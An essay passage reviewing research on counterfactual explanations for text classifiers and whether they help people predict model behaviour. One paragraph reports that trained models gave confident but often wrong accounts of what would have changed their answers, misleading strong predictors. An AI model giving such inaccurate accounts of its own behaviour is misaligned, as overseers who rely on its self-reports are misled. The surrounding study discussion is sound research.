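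Howard and colleagues used these texts as extra training data for sentiment classifiers. These classifiers matched or beat those trained on two sources of automatic minimal edits in every test. On most data from other domains, such as product reviews and tweets, they also beat classifiers trained on edits by people. But the training data still needed texts at least moderately close to the originals.

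This is good evidence for larger edits in training data, but it has little bearing on explanation. The method doesn't use the classifier it is supposed to improve, so its texts can't explain that classifier's decisions. An edit that fails to change a text's true label can also be harmful in training but useful in explanation. One minimal edit in the comparison changed "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" to "Fortunately", but the review of the game stayed positive. Adding it to the training data as a negative review would teach a classifier something false. If an existing classifier labelled it negative, the edit would have exposed an error worth fixing.

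*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) also supports training on realistic edits. When the training data contained misleading correlations, models trained on plausible counterfactuals were more accurate than models trained on adversarial examples.

A better argument for larger edits in explanations is that people may not mind them. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings by 206 people and found that measures such as closeness don't fully account for people's preferences. More complex explanations weren't necessarily less satisfying. However, people can be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing about the model.

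### Do counterfactuals help people predict a model?

One way to measure understanding is to ask people to predict a model's output on new inputs, with and without an explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods this way on text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in very few cases, and people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them.

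In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactuals on 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Some saw a single counterfactual house, some saw ranges of feature values that would change the prediction, some saw feature importance scores, and the rest saw no explanation. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw a single counterfactual estimated prices slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.079). Those who saw ranges did significantly better.

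Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between ranges and single counterfactuals, though they call ranges clearly superior. Estimating the true price is also different from understanding the model. When participants had to predict the AI's output for new houses without seeing an explanation, no group did significantly better than another. For text, the nearest equivalent of a range might be several edits of the same sentence that together show which words flip the label and which don't.

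Explanations in words have had better results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. Both people and language-model judges predicted better when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. However, the study tested ordinary written explanations, not counterfactual texts.

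Incorrect counterfactual claims can make predictions of a model's behaviour worse. After the training in *Would this change your answer?*, models gave confident, specific but often wrong accounts of what would have changed their behaviour. These accounts helped weak language models predict the trained models' behaviour but misled strong ones. A counterfactual text that someone has run through the classifier can't be wrong in this way, although readers may still generalise too far from it.

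The title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations", so tests that replace people with language models may not measure what an explanation contributes. A direct test could show one group of people the Columbo review with "best" changed to "worst", and a second group a larger, more natural rewrite of the same review. Both groups would then predict the classifier's label for other reviews that contain one harsh word among much praise. If the first group predicted better, that would be evidence that closeness helps people understand the classifier.
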